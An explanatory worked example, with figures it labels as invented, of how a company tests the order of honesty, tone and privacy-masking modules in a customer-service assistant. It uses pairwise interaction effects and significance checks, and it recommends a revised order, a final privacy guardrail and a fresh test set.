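Suppose a company tests three modules for a customer-service assistant. H rewrites answers to be honest about uncertainty, T rewrites them to be friendlier, and P masks private data. The planned order is H, T, P. The company uses 400 drafts chosen to give every module plenty to do, and takes a majority vote over three runs. At least 80% of responses must pass on honesty, 80% on tone and 90% on keeping the draft's facts, and no response may reveal private data. The invented figures below show the percentage of responses that pass.

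| Condition | Honesty | Tone | Privacy | Facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No modules | 70 | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| Module that does nothing | 71 | 59 | 90 | 100 |
| H | 90 | 58 | 90 | 98 |
| T | 66 | 85 | 89 | 97 |
| P | 70 | 60 | 99 | 100 |
| H, T | 74 | 85 | 89 | 95 |
| T, H | 89 | 82 | 89 | 95 |
| H, P | 90 | 58 | 99 | 98 |
| P, H | 90 | 58 | 96 | 98 |
| T, P | 66 | 85 | 99 | 97 |
| P, T | 66 | 85 | 93 | 97 |
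| H, T, P (planned) | 74 | 84 | 99 | 95 |
| T, H, P | 88 | 82 | 99 | 95 |

The planned order fails on honesty because T interferes with H. In the pair tests, running T after H lowers honesty from 90 to 74, an interaction of 74 − 90 − 66 + 70 = −12. When T runs first, the interaction is +3. The pair's order-free error on honesty is 0.11, and its order sensitivity is 0.15. The module that does nothing moved no score by more than one point, so the 15-point gap between the two orders is very unlikely to be noise. The logs would probably show T deleting phrases such as "we can't be sure".

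P works best after both rewriters, because each sometimes restores a private detail from the customer's request. The pair tests therefore point to the order T, H, P, which is why the company added the final row to its test. Pair results are not always consistent with a single order. If P had worked best before T, no order would have fit all three results, and the company would have had to change a module.

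On honesty, 62 drafts fail in the planned order but pass in the new one, and 6 do the reverse. Tone is two points lower in the new order, because 28 drafts pass only in the planned order and 20 only in the new one. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten, so the drop in tone may not be real.

The company should adopt T, H, P, but it isn't ready to release the stack. The tone score of 82 has a margin of error of about four points, so the true figure could be below 80. Four responses in 400 still reveal private data, and no order does better. The company therefore needs a final guardrail that blocks such responses. It also needs a second test on new drafts, because a score used to select an order tends to overstate how well that order performs. The guardrail only reads the finished text, so the company can try it on the saved responses first, without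 rerunning the rewriters, and count how many harmless ones it blocks.
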